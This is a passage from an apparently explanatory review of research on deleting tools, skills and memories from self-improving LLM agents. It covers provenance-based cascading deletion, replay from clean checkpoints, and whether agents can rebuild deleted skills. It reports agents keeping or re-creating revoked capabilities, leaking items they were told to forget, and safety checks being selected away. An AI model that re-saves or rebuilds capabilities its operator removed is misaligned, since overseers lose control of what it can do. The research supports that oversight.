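This is the same problem as stopping water from flowing from a source to a drain by cutting pipes with the smallest total capacity. A pipe of capacity 5 runs from the source to the reminder skill. Another pipe runs from the reminder skill to the mailer, and it can't be cut because the skill needs the mailer. A pipe of capacity 3 runs from the mailer to the drain. Whatever is still connected to the source after the cut gets rebuilt.

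Cutting the reminder skill's pipe means giving up a gain of 5, while cutting the mailer's pipe means accepting a loss of 3. The cheapest cut is therefore 3. It leaves both items connected to the source, and the result is 5 − 3 = 2, as before. With hundreds of candidates, the best total is still the sum of all the possible gains minus the cheapest cut, and the uncuttable pipes rule out any selection that leaves out something an item needs. Standard algorithms find the minimum cut exactly without trying every combination. (A fixed limit on total cost would turn this into a form of the knapsack problem, which is much harder in general.)

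Zhao and colleagues compared the exact method with a greedy one that picks items by their ratio of value to cost. After deletions on ToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, the exact method restored more of the repairable items (22.4% versus 20.3%) with less repair work.

### Results with every link recorded

The tests used ToolBench and MemoryArena, a benchmark of long tasks that depend on memory. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected material usable across both benchmarks and all three kinds of event. At least 92.4% of agents' later actions still relied on invalid information. With MemoRepair, both figures were 0%.

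The six systems have no function for withdrawing descendants, so the comparison shows only what ordinary memory software leaves behind. The 0% follows from the design more than from measurement, because withdrawing everything in the affected set leaves nothing affected in service if the provenance graph is complete. A simple baseline that withdrew everything and repaired nothing also scored 0%.

The table gives the share of repairable items that returned to service in the experiment. An item counts as repairable if the system had found a possible way to repair it. The maximum is the share that returned when the system attempted every rebuild it could.

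| Event | ToolBench: MemoRepair | ToolBench: maximum | MemoryArena: MemoRepair | MemoryArena: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 33.1% | 35.6% |
| Migration | 36.5% | 38.7% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

MemoRepair restores close to the maximum possible for 57% to 76% of the repair cost, but little can be restored after a deletion. Items derived from a corrected fact can be rebuilt from the new version, whereas a deletion leaves no replacement. On MemoryArena, most of the records and answers derived from a deleted fact couldn't be recomputed without it. More than three quarters of the repairable items on ToolBench, and nearly 95% on MemoryArena, stayed out of service after a deletion.

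It is unclear how much this loss would hurt an agent's work. Zhao and colleagues report a better task score after withdrawal than after doing nothing. But they calculate that score from the state of the stored items and subtract points for each stale one, so withdrawal could score higher even if the agent completed fewer tasks.

They also tested a skill stored as trained weights in a small add-on to the model. Withdrawing the affected files ended the use of stale material but hardly changed what the add-on had learned. Its score for suppressing the deleted material rose only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Adjusting the weights alone raised suppression to 85.7%, yet stale use remained at 83.4% because the old files were still available. Doing both brought suppression to 86.4% and stale use to zero. An operator whose agent has trained on its own tools therefore needs to both withdraw the affected files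 and adjust the weights.

### When links are missing

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that MemoRepair depends on a complete graph, and tested what happens without one by removing some of its links.

| Links missing | Affected material still usable |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

With one link in twenty missing, MemoRepair left nearly as much affected material in use as the best of the six ordinary memory systems.

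The five-artifact graph shows why small gaps in the record matter. It has four links, and losing one hides two of the five artifacts on average. If the harness failed to record that the mailer came from the log, a search from the log would miss the other four artifacts. Losing the link between the mailer and the cached results would hide the results and the summary. Losing either of the other two links would hide one artifact.

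Long chains make this worse. If an artifact is d links away from the root, and each link is missing with probability p, the search fails to reach it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

For chains of 19 links, this gives 9.1%, 17.4%, 31.9% and 62.3% for the four rows of the table, close to the measured results. The match suggests that the risk grows as a library ages and the agent builds new tools on older ones. It doesn't prove that the benchmark's chains were that long, and real graphs have branches and alternative routes.

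Some kinds of link are probably more likely to go missing than others. A harness can easily record that one skill calls another, but it is less likely to record that the agent read an old program in its conversation and wrote something similar. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that compressing records into lossy summaries destroys the history that a cascading deletion would follow.

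Recording links can also use more tokens than it saves. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a language model decide which earlier memories supported each new one. One such model used about 100,000 tokens per test episode, while the resulting graph saved only 2,100 to 2,500 tokens of repair work. Logging links with ordinary software added 1.8 milliseconds and 384 bytes per episode, but in that test the rules connecting the memories were known in advance, and an agent that writes free-form summaries has no such rules.

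### Does everything derived have to go?

Chae and colleagues also questioned whether a clean-up needs every link. In their main experiment, an assistant received 24 facts about a supply chain, six of them wrong, and built several layers of conclusions on them. Each wrong fact was corrected 20 steps after it arrived, and by then only about a quarter of the conclusions drawn from it were wrong. A conclusion based on a wrong fact can still be true. For example, the conclusion that at least one of two ports is open holds if only one of them is closed.

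The language model recorded only the links that seemed to support each conclusion. With five layers of reasoning, its graph led to only about half of the descendants, yet across all depths it reached 95% to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair. A graph with the same numbers of correct and incorrect links, chosen at random, reached only 66% to 68%. The model did better because its links nearly always included a certificate, a set of inputs that guarantees the conclusion whatever the other inputs turn out to be. The conclusion can therefore become wrong only if one of those inputs changes.

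The model's graph would have left 44% to 45% of the affected material in use by MemoRepair's measure, even though it repaired nearly everything that was wrong. The losses from missing links may therefore look worse than they are, but only if the goal is accuracy. Chae and colleagues studied corrections, and a deletion often has a different purpose. The shop's note about mailing everyone in one batch may accurately describe what worked, and the operator may still want it gone. The same applies to a private address or a dangerous procedure, which can do harm even when it is correct.

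The savings also depend on redundancy. In a second test, Chae and colleagues used questions where each step uses the answer from the one before. When an earlier fact changed, 94% to 100% of the affected intermediate answers changed too, so a clean-up could skip almost none of them. Tools that call other tools seem closer to this case. The reminder skill, for example, has no second mailer to fall back on.

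### Is a tool library a ratchet?

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. They describe a growing tool library as a ratchet, in which the agent gains capabilities, keeps them and combines them into new ones, and they call this process "effectively irreversible".

Lin and colleagues mainly argue that an agent that improves itself selects for tools that help it finish tasks and has no comparable reason to become less capable. Safety checks take time and block some actions, so the same selection may remove them while keeping a risky but useful tool. Later versions of the agent then inherit the resulting library. Tools can also be more dangerous in combination. One that reads files and one that sends email may each be harmless alone, but together they can send private files to a stranger. Lin and colleagues also report that neither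 of the two agent frameworks they examined, OpenClaw and Hermes, could revoke a capability or return a saved skill to an earlier version.

This is a plausible account of what happens when nobody intervenes, but it doesn't show that an operator can't intervene. If selection discards safety tools, libraries do lose tools, just the wrong ones. Combinations can also help the operator, because deleting the email tool disables every combination that needs it. Lin and colleagues themselves treat edits to an agent's prompts and memories as reversible, unlike changes to its weights, and a saved tool is a file just as prompts and memories are. Hermes's skill ledger allows this kind of reversal, so the lack of rollback is not inherent in such agents.

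Deletion with provenance provides more direct evidence against irreversibility. When the provenance links were complete, MemoRepair took every affected artifact out of service, and in Saleh and colleagues' tests the deleted secret could no longer be recovered. *More Memory, Worse Agents* also concludes that the influence that remains after a parent is deleted "need not be irreversible". These results show that a library can shrink, although an agent could still write a similar tool again.

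The ratchet is more convincing as a description of current practice. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it, and 27 with any kind of rollback. The survey covers only a selection of the field, but the imbalance is large. Few systems are likely to have the complete graph that a cascading deletion needs, and an operator can't reliably create one afterwards, because a summary that omits its sources doesn't show where it came from. In a library that has grown for months without records of sources, the operator won't know which files to delete, even though deleting any one of them may be easy.

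## Does a running agent lose what has been deleted?

A cascading deletion clears what an agent has stored, but it doesn't remove what the agent has already read into its current session. An agent in the middle of a task has usually read some of the deleted material.

### What a live session holds

Besides the stored memories it started with, a live session holds the transcript, including everything the agent's tools have returned. It may also hold plans that the agent has made but not yet carried out. When the transcript gets too long, the harness has the model summarize the older part and continues from the summary. This process is called compaction.

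A running language model keeps an attention cache, usually called the KV cache. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token it calculates a set of numbers that it uses to process later tokens. Storing these numbers saves it from reprocessing the whole conversation every time it adds a token. Each token's numbers depend on the text before it, so the cache can hold traces of an earlier passage even at positions where the text never mentions that passage.

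When the coding agent Claude Code uses a skill, the skill's instructions enter the conversation as a message and stay there even if the user then deletes the skill's folder, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. Deleting the folder does remove the skill from the session's list. The instructions may also survive compaction, because Claude Code puts back the latest copy of each skill it has used, up to 5,000 tokens per skill and 25,000 in total. Any tool permissions that came with the skill expire when the user sends the next message, so the agent can still have the instructions after losing the permissions.

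OpenClaw keeps old skills in running sessions by design. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, a session holds on to the version of each library skill it selected, and removing a skill from the library only prevents new selections. (This rule covers the managed library. The skills an OpenClaw agent learns for itself are in a separate store.)

In Hermes the delay can be much longer. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* explains that Hermes copies its memory files into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, once per session and then leaves the copy unchanged to keep the attention cache valid. Deleting a memory changes the file immediately, but the prompt doesn't change until the next session. On a messaging service such as Telegram, one session continues through restarts and can last for weeks. The online shop's operator could delete the line about mailing all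 affected customers in one batch, reboot the machine, and find the agent still following it. A new session would load the corrected file, but the agent could still look up the original messages in Hermes's searchable database of past conversations.

### A twin that never saw the item

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for forgetting in a live session, called execution-state unlearning. After the operator removes an item, the agent must behave like an agent that went through the same session without ever seeing it. The item might be a home address that a user no longer wants the agent to have, or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. By the time a detector flags such an instruction, the agent may already have worked it into its summaries and plans.

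Yao and colleagues describe a session as a series of steps. At step t the agent receives an input oₜ, such as a user's message or a tool's result, and moves to a new state:

Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

R is everything in the session that the system can reconstruct, including the attention cache, working memory and pending plans. F is the model and the harness together. The session has T steps, and the item first arrives at step τ. The twin starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, except that the item is missing from step τ.

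The two agents are identical before step τ because they started alike and received the same inputs. The first τ − 1 steps of the real session therefore match the twin's, and the operator can keep them, including their attention cache. Each token's cached values depend only on the text up to that token, so cutting off the cache just before the item leaves exactly the cache the twin would have had.

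From step τ onwards, each step reads a state that includes the item, so the item may have influenced any later reply, summary or plan. Many of these were probably unaffected, but proving this would require tracing the influence of individual tokens through the model, which the theory assumes nobody can do. Yao and colleagues conclude that "computation cannot be edited, only replayed."

### Replay from a clean checkpoint

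Their method restores a checkpoint from before the item arrived, then replays the later inputs without the item. They prove that this produces exactly the twin's state. The two states are the same at the checkpoint. Whenever the states match and the next input is the one the twin would have received, F produces the same result for both, so the states still match after that step. They therefore match at the end of the session.

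The proof needs three assumptions:

- The agent is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always lead to the same next state. Fixing the source of randomness is enough.
- The replayed inputs match those the twin would have received.
- The agent has committed no external effects since the item arrived, so its surroundings can also return to how they were.

Operators can achieve determinism on hardware they control. With matching random seeds, the replayed agent's text matched the twin's token for token in all 450 comparisons. Determinism is harder to guarantee on other hardware because of rounding differences in graphics processors.

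The assumption about inputs can fail when people are involved. Suppose an employee sees the bulk mailer work and asks the agent to send late-payment reminders the same way. The twin never had the mailer, so the employee might never have made that request. A replay can reproduce a tool's result from a snapshot, but it can't show what a person would have said instead. Yao and colleagues list this among the method's limits.

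Real work usually breaks the third assumption. If the agent loads the mailer at step 180 and emails four hundred customers at step 185, a replay can't recall the emails. The system of Yao and colleagues simulates consequential actions during a replay, which prevents them from happening twice but doesn't undo the originals. After the replay, the agent may be in exactly the same state as a twin that never sent the notice, even though four hundred customers have received it. The operator then has to tell the agent what was sent, which the twin wouldn't know, so a perfect match with the twin isn't desirable.

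The method also needs a full record of the session's inputs, which includes the item the operator wants the agent to forget. The operator has to keep that record where the agent can't read it.

### What a replay costs

The steps that need replaying are τ, τ + 1, and so on up to T, so their number is

T − (τ − 1) = T − τ + 1

In the worst case, no exact method can use F fewer times. If the item changed every later state, the last stored state that the twin shares is the one after step τ − 1, and each use of F advances the agent by only one step.

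If an item enters a 200-step session at step 180, the agent has to replay 200 − 180 + 1 = 21 steps, about a tenth of the work of rerunning the whole session. If the nearest clean checkpoint is after step 150, the agent replays 50 steps instead, and the result is still exact. If the item enters at step 20, the agent has to replay 181 steps, which saves very little. The longer the item goes unnoticed, the more steps the agent has to replay, so fast detection saves work as well as limiting harm.

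Steps involve different amounts of text, but measurements followed the same pattern. When Yao and colleagues moved the item from the first turn of a test session to the last, the number of tokens recomputed in the replay fell from 1,218 to 162. Rerunning the whole session recomputed 1,330 tokens wherever the item was.

### How other ways of forgetting compare

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 280 episodes adapted from three existing test suites. In 100 episodes from LongMemEval, the item was a fact loaded from memory, and in 100 from ToolSandbox it was an identifier returned by a tool. The other 80 came from AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking and travel. In each episode the agent began with clean work, received the item, and then used it in an answer and often in a summary or plan. A second run without the item served as the twin.

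The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the most informative of the nine baselines. A leak means the item appeared in the agent's answer, a tool call, or something it wrote to memory. The last column shows how much the agent's tool use differed from the twin's, where 0 means no difference.

| What happened after the item arrived | LongMemEval leaks | ToolSandbox leaks | AgentDojo leaks | Difference from twin |
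|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 |
| Memory record deleted | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 |
| Agent told to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 0.39 |
| Source text removed, derived material kept | 84% | 94% | 39% | 0.33 |
| Source and derived material removed, no replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Known wording removed everywhere, session rebuilt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.39 |
| Replay from a clean checkpoint | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
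| Whole session run again without the item | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Deleting the memory record changed nothing because the session had already loaded the item, so the agent didn't need to look it up again. In ToolSandbox, 98% of these leaks were in the parts of tool calls that decide where an action goes, such as an address, so they could have sent a real action to the wrong place.

The test question on AgentDojo never called for the item, so telling the agent to forget it seemed to work perfectly. Yao and colleagues then tried six kinds of question on 30 episodes from each of the three suites. In every episode, at least one question got the agent to reveal the item. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was enough by itself in 87% to 100% of episodes.

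These figures count only leaks where the item's wording appears. To find influence that leaves no such trace, Yao and colleagues gave the agent a preference against one of two similar providers, withdrew the preference, and asked the agent to choose, in 30 episodes that covered both orders of the providers. An agent whose source text had been removed still avoided the unwanted provider 80% of the time, without ever mentioning the reason. The twin, which had never seen the preference, avoided that provider 32% of the time, so the leftover influence accounts for about 48 percentage points. Rebuilding the session without the known wording did no better until the researchers added the provider's name to the list of forbidden words. Removing wording works only if the operator knows every form the item has taken, and a model that writes its own notes will often paraphrase.

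Cutting only the item's entries out of the attention cache also failed. The item still leaked in 13% to 93% of episodes, depending on the suite, and the agent's actions were further from the twin's than if nobody had intervened. The remaining entries had been calculated while the item was present, and the gap disrupted the model's processing. This mainly affects software that edits a cache directly. Serving systems normally reuse cached entries only when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, so an operator who sends a cleaned transcript should not get the contaminated part back.

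Restricting an agent's actions is not a substitute for cleaning its state. One baseline kept the deleted item out of identifiers in tool calls, but the agent still leaked it through free text about as often as with no intervention. Adding a replay reduced the leaks to zero.

On average, the replay recomputed 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for rerunning the whole session. Most of this reduction doesn't require the new method, since a rerun that reused the cache for the clean opening recomputed only 202. The rest came from copying later turns that didn't depend on the item instead of generating them again. The experiment supplied the information about which turns were independent, but a real system would have to work this out itself. If every later turn depends on the item, the replay and the cached rerun recompute the same number of tokens.

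The models were small. Yao and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Qwen2.5 and Mistral models of about 7 billion parameters, and when they removed only the source text, the item still leaked in 84% to 100% of episodes. A stronger model might more reliably follow an instruction to forget, or might be better at inferring the item from what remains. The failure of deletion seems less likely to depend on the model's strength, because the item is still in the text the model reads.

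### Keeping messages apart

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* applies a similar rule to conversations with chatbots. If a message was in the model's context when it wrote a reply, that reply is suspect, and so is any later reply written with that reply in context. In one example, a user says they live in Paris and later asks questions whose answers depend on it. Even after the messages that name Paris are deleted, the model can still infer the city from the remaining replies. Limiting the model to the last five messages doesn't help, because it can repeat information from one reply in the next.

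Commercial chatbots had the same problem. The paper shows Microsoft's Copilot referring to a fact that the user had removed from the saved memories and asked the chatbot to forget. Copilot could still do this because the fact was in the chat history. Google's Gemini let users delete individual prompts but kept the replies that depended on them.

In an ordinary conversation, each reply has the previous messages in its context, so strictly deleting an item would also mean removing everything after it. Yao and colleagues accept this and regenerate what comes after. DeLLM, the system in *Eternal Sunshine*, tries to avoid this by limiting what each reply can depend on. It treats every question as a new session and gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the question. Fewer replies then depend on a deleted item, and unrelated parts of the conversation can stay.

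In tests with 100 sets of personal facts, an ordinary agent with memory, running on GPT-4.1 nano, still answered 96% of questions about facts the user had asked it to remove. With DeLLM, the figure was 2.5%, close to the 1% for a model with no memory. DeLLM answered every question about the facts that remained. On a set of facts about invented authors, the ordinary agent running on GPT-5 nano improved from 89% to 95% after the deletion requests, probably because each request repeated the fact to be forgotten.

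Searching for similar messages was a poor alternative to tracking dependencies. In a smaller test, a search broad enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate removed so much else that accuracy on the remaining facts fell from 100% to 25.8%.

DeLLM's short contexts can raise or lower accuracy. On questions about conversations of around 60 messages, accuracy fell from 84% to 79% with GPT-4.1 nano and from 76% to 69% with GPT-5 nano, because the answer was sometimes in a message that DeLLM had not retrieved. On the 440 facts about authors, a much longer record, accuracy rose from 68% to 89% and from 82% to 84% for the same two models, probably because they had less irrelevant text to read. An agent writing and debugging a program could do worse with short contexts, since it needs its recent code, error messages and plans together. *Eternal Sunshine* leaves tool calls and their results to future work.

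### Three kinds of residue

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three kinds of residue that can remain after deletion.

| Residue | Meaning | Example from the bulk-email case |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The agent can still read the item | The mailer's code is in the transcript |
| Behavioural | The item still influences the agent's decisions | The agent chooses to write to everyone at once, without mentioning the mailer |
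| Derivational | The agent can reconstruct the item from what is left | Test logs and the reminder skill show how the mailer worked |

Content residue is the easiest kind to look for, but it can be in unexpected places. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that version 2.2.1 of Mem0, a widely used memory system, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. An operator could find that copy by searching for the text. A text search would have missed the withdrawn preference, which affected the agent's choices without appearing in its answers. It would also have missed the secret that Saleh and colleagues divided among three records.

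Behavioural residue can be detected only by comparing the agent with one that never had the deleted item, and derivational residue only by trying to reconstruct the item. These tests can give false reassurance. Saleh and colleagues found that a model could reveal the correct secret and still score zero, because it put the answer in a different field from the one the scoring software read. They separately measured whether an agent saved a recovered secret to memory again. A running session can also re-save a deleted tool, so an operator who deletes a file during the session may later find a new copy. It is safer to stop the session before deleting anything.

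### From facts to tools

The tests by Yao and colleagues concern facts, identifiers and preferences, not programs that an agent has written. Their negative results probably carry over to skills made of written instructions, because these enter the conversation as text, just as facts do, and the agent needs no file to keep following them. But a program has to exist somewhere before it can run, so if the session contains only the mailer's name and description, deleting the file makes the next call fail. If the agent wrote or read the code during the session, the transcript contains a copy that the agent can save again. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested revoked skills directly and found that agents could restore them from leftovers such as transcripts and old schemas.

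A tool is also harder to detect by its text than a home address, because two programs can do the same job with almost no code in common. The provider test, which looked at what the agent chose, is therefore a better model for checking tools than the tests that searched for a string.

The positive result carries over less well, because the theorem is about removing an input. It applies if the mailer came from outside the session, for example if the agent loaded it from the skill library at step 180. The twin is then an agent whose library had no mailer, and replaying from step 179 reproduces that twin. But if the agent wrote the mailer itself, the code was a response to the employee's request to notify four hundred customers, not an input. If the operator restores the state from just before that request and replays the same inputs, a deterministic agent will write the same mailer again, token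 for token. To get a different result, the operator has to change something the agent receives, such as the request, its instructions or its tools.

Even when the mailer did come from the library, an agent that matches the twin may still send bulk email, because it may well be able to write a bulk mailer without ever having seen one. It can't produce a customer's address that way.

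## Can the agent write the deleted tool again?

If an agent can write a deleted tool again, deletion does little more than delay it and use some tokens. Whether the agent can do this depends on how much of the capability was in the file and how much is in the model. Experiments that remove skills from agents give a rough measure of this, although researchers ran most of them to learn which skills are worth keeping, not how to contain an agent.

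### Taking the library away

Early tests of this kind used Minecraft agents. When Wang and colleagues removed only Voyager's skill library, GPT-4 could still write programs but had no earlier ones to call, and the agent's progress levelled off in the later stages. *Odyssey* (2024) describes a similar agent running on a model with 8 billion parameters, which could hardly write working code for the agent without the library. A library probably matters more when the model is weak, and both models are weak by current standards.

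*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, in 18 combinations of model and harness, on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without human-written skills. Automatic checks determined whether the agent passed each task. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them, so an agent that lost all these skills would still pass about two thirds as many tasks as before.

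The loss varies widely between tasks. The skills added 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. One task was to analyse hedge funds' filings with the US financial regulator, and its skill covers where to find the filings and how to read them. On that task, 68.5% of runs succeeded with the skill and none without it. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialist procedures that were rare in the models' training data. Writing a bulk mailer is ordinary programming, so the model can probably supply most of what is lost when one is deleted.

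Zhang and Long's November 2026 audit, *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found that some of the measured benefit comes from quirks in the grading. They compared the benchmark's instructions, skills and grading software, and reanalysed 8,769 public runs. In three tasks, the grading relied on a rule or definition that was in the skill but not in the instructions. One task asks for the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate, to within ten metres. Three ways of calculating it gave 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres, and only the method named in the skill passed. An agent that loses this skill can still calculate distances and has lost only one convention, which it would recover by reading it anywhere else.

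Those three tasks supplied 17% of the total benefit. Without them, the average gain in Zhang and Long's data falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. Of the 83 tasks they could analyse, 30 showed a statistically significant gain from skills and none showed a significant loss. But with at most three runs per condition, a loss on a single task was detectable only if it exceeded roughly 24 to 30 points.

Zhang and Long also report that some runs described as "without skills" did have them. The OpenHands harness comes with 48 skills of its own, and they appeared in four of the six no-skill runs whose opening prompts the benchmark's maintainers had extracted. An operator who empties an agent's skill library may also leave the harness's own skills in place.

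### Deleting what the model can already do

The closest thing to a direct test of deletion comes from work on public skill libraries, whose curators want to retire skills that models no longer need. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, call a skill "internalized" if a given model can do without it. To find out, they had a language model write a task that calls for the skill's content without giving it away, and then had the target model attempt the task three times without the skill. The skill counts as internalized if

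U ≥ 0.8, and A′ − U′ > 0.1 for at least one other model

U is the average share of the relevant checks that the target model passes without the skill. A′ and U′ are the other model's scores with and without the skill. The second condition excludes tasks so easy that no model benefits from the skill, and it ruled out nearly half of the high scores.

Comparing the target model's own scores with and without the skill is not enough to decide whether to retire it, because the scores can be about equal whether the model succeeds both times or fails both times. Similarly, if an operator deletes a tool and the agent's results don't change, the agent may have kept the capability or may never have had it.

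By this measure, the model Qwen3.6-27B had internalized 26.4% of the 844 skills in the main library that met the second condition. In another library, where the researchers could not apply that condition, it scored at least 0.8 on 13.8% of the skills. Most public skills therefore contain something that this model doesn't reliably supply by itself, so deleting them would make a difference.

The researchers then deleted skills from SkillsBench and ran its tasks again. Deleting every skill lowered the agent's average reward by 19.1 points. Deleting only the 18 that the model had internalized made no detectable difference. The average rose by 0.2 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.4 to a gain of 2.7. Those deletions affected only 17 of the 81 tasks, so the average loss on those 17 could still be as large as about 11 points.

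Deleting the 18 skills did not reduce the agent's performance. That is a good result for a curator, but it would be a failure for an operator trying to take those abilities away. The skills in this experiment came from libraries, and the tested model had not written them. An agent's own tools are probably closer to what its model can already do, since the model has written them at least once.

Deleting a skill can remove an ability from one model but not from another. Between pairs of the four models in the study, the result differed for 14% to 23% of skills, and for 37% of skills it was not the same across all four. If an operator deletes a tool and later upgrades the agent's model, the agent may therefore regain the ability without anyone restoring the file.

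### Skills written without trying them

SkillsBench also tested whether agents could write the skills themselves. In one session, the agent received a task without the human-written skills and was told to write its own but not to solve the task. In a new session, the agent then attempted the task with those skills. The table gives the pass rates.

| Agent | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Human-written skills |
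|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. (The loss of 1.3 points that Jiang and colleagues cite appears to come from an earlier version of the benchmark.) The lower scores seem encouraging for deletion, because they suggest that agents can't replace deleted skills.

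But poor skills are only one of several causes of this result. Li and colleagues examined twelve of the Codex and Gemini runs, and in ten the agent never opened or mentioned its new skills. In a Claude Code run, the first session produced and checked a correct 3D file, left it in a temporary folder as its instructions required, and was still writing the skill when the run ended. Some skills did contain mistakes. One stated that a scan's measurements were in millimetres, and both runs that used it were wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the benchmark later began accepting that interpretation too.

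The no-skills column is more relevant to deletion, because an agent that loses a tool can attempt the task without first writing a guide. Without skills, these agents succeeded in 36% to 47% of cases. The test also differs from the way an agent usually makes a tool. The agents that wrote guides had to describe a procedure they had not tried, whereas Voyager saved only programs that had worked.

### Skills improved by trial and error

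Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, tested what agents can write when they do get feedback. Their procedure starts from a skill template that names the task but gives no advice. An optimizing agent reads records of attempts at the task, identifies what went wrong, and writes one or two new versions of the skill. It tests them and sends each to a separate reviewer, which rejects versions that make no substantive change or that the agent doing the task never loads. The optimizing agent then picks a version to continue from, or stops. It may write up to four versions in all. Its own instructions are also a skill, which it had improved earlier by the same procedure.

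On 83 SkillsBench tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in Codex, agents using these skills passed 60.7%. They passed 45.5% with no skill, 42.9% with skills they had written without feedback, and 56.4% with human-written skills. They passed 55.9% with skills from an optimizing agent that used its original instructions, so most of the gain came from trial and error and the rest from the improved instructions.

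The tasks most relevant to deletion are those the agent never completed without a skill but completed at least 40% of the time with a human-written one. On these tasks, the skill file supplied something the agent needed that the model lacked.

| Skill used on these tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Written by the agent without feedback | 1.5% |
| Improved by trial and error | 29.2% |
| Human-written | 58.5% |

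The agent recovered half the benefit of the human-written skills through trial and error, without access to those skills. On selected tasks where the procedure had already worked well, the pass rate rose from 12.5% with no skill to 47.5% when the agent could write one new version and 82.5% when it could write up to eight.

Improving one skill took 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens on average. This is a rough estimate of the tokens needed to rebuild a skill that the model doesn't already have. A simple program, like the spreadsheet tools in Wei and colleagues' demonstration, takes far fewer.

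The procedure also needs an automatic check of whether each attempt succeeded, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Many tool-writing agents have such a check in their everyday work. For example, a mailer either delivers its test messages or returns an error. Deletion is therefore likely to last longer if the operator also removes the agent's means of testing a replacement, such as the code sandbox or access to the mail service.

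Losing the ability to run code matters most for tools that do heavy calculation. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, tested agents on investment tasks such as building a portfolio under constraints. Across eight models, human-written packages of instructions and programs raised the average score by 16.2 points. Instructions the agents wrote for themselves raised it by 0.5 points. The human-written instructions alone added 5.6 points, and the programs alone added 19.5.

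Models could often set up a calculation correctly but made small errors when copying hundreds of numbers into it. The programs avoided these errors by reading the numbers directly. The agents in this test wrote documents rather than programs, so the test doesn't show whether they could have rebuilt the programs. It does suggest that deleting a program can remove much more of an agent's ability than deleting the program's instructions, if the agent can't write and run another.

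### What the model would write anyway

A tool can contain both what the model would produce by itself and what it learned from elsewhere. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They had six models rewrite human-written skills thirty times in succession. Each time, the model had to find problems and improve the text without a task, test result or outside judgement to guide it.

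The skills got worse as they were rewritten. On SkillsBench, agents' average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the thirtieth. On a set of logic questions, thirty rewrites lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.4%, the models' score with no skill.

To find out what the rewrites had lost, the researchers first had each model write ten versions of every skill from a one-sentence description of its topic, without seeing the human-written text. They then split the human-written text into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. A language model judged how many of the ten versions stated each item, and whether the item was still there after the rewrites.

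On average, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten samples survived thirty rewrites, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. The gap doesn't seem to depend on the judge. When a second model repeated the judgements for 20 tasks, the gap between items in none of the samples and the rest was 52.5 points, compared with 49.5 for the original judge.

Guo and colleagues also restored the lost items to see which ones mattered. On SkillsBench, restoring the items that appeared in none of the ten samples recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, and restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4. Much of a skill's value therefore came from what only the expert had supplied.

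The study did not test deletion, so applying its results to deletion is an inference. If an operator deletes a skill and the agent writes a replacement, the replacement will probably contain most of what appeared in all ten samples and little of what appeared in none. Deletion would then remove the expert's contribution but not the model's. A tool that the agent wrote unaided would lose much less, because most of it came from the model.

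Even such a tool can contain something the agent had to discover. Suppose the first version of the bulk mailer failed because the mail provider blocks anyone who sends more than fifty messages a minute, so the agent added a pause. After the deletion, the agent could immediately write the loop and the template again, but it would not know about the limit until the provider blocked it again, unless a memory summary or another derived artifact mentioned the limit.

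The ten samples also underestimate what a model can produce with more attempts. If a model states a particular item in one attempt out of ten, the chance that ten attempts all miss it is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

About a third of such items would therefore look as if only the expert could have supplied them. An agent at work can try more than ten times and has files, documentation and error messages to guide it, whereas the sampled models had only a one-sentence topic. The study rewrote only the skills' documents and left any accompanying scripts unchanged, so its findings apply less to programs than to written advice.

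### Records of the tool at work

Execution records can also help an agent replace a deleted tool. In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) considered companies that let customers use an agent but keep its skills secret. They found that a language model could infer a usable version of a hidden skill from records of the agent's work. Across five kinds of task, three model families and three harnesses, agents with the inferred skills succeeded 6.88 percentage points more often on average than agents with the original skill switched off.

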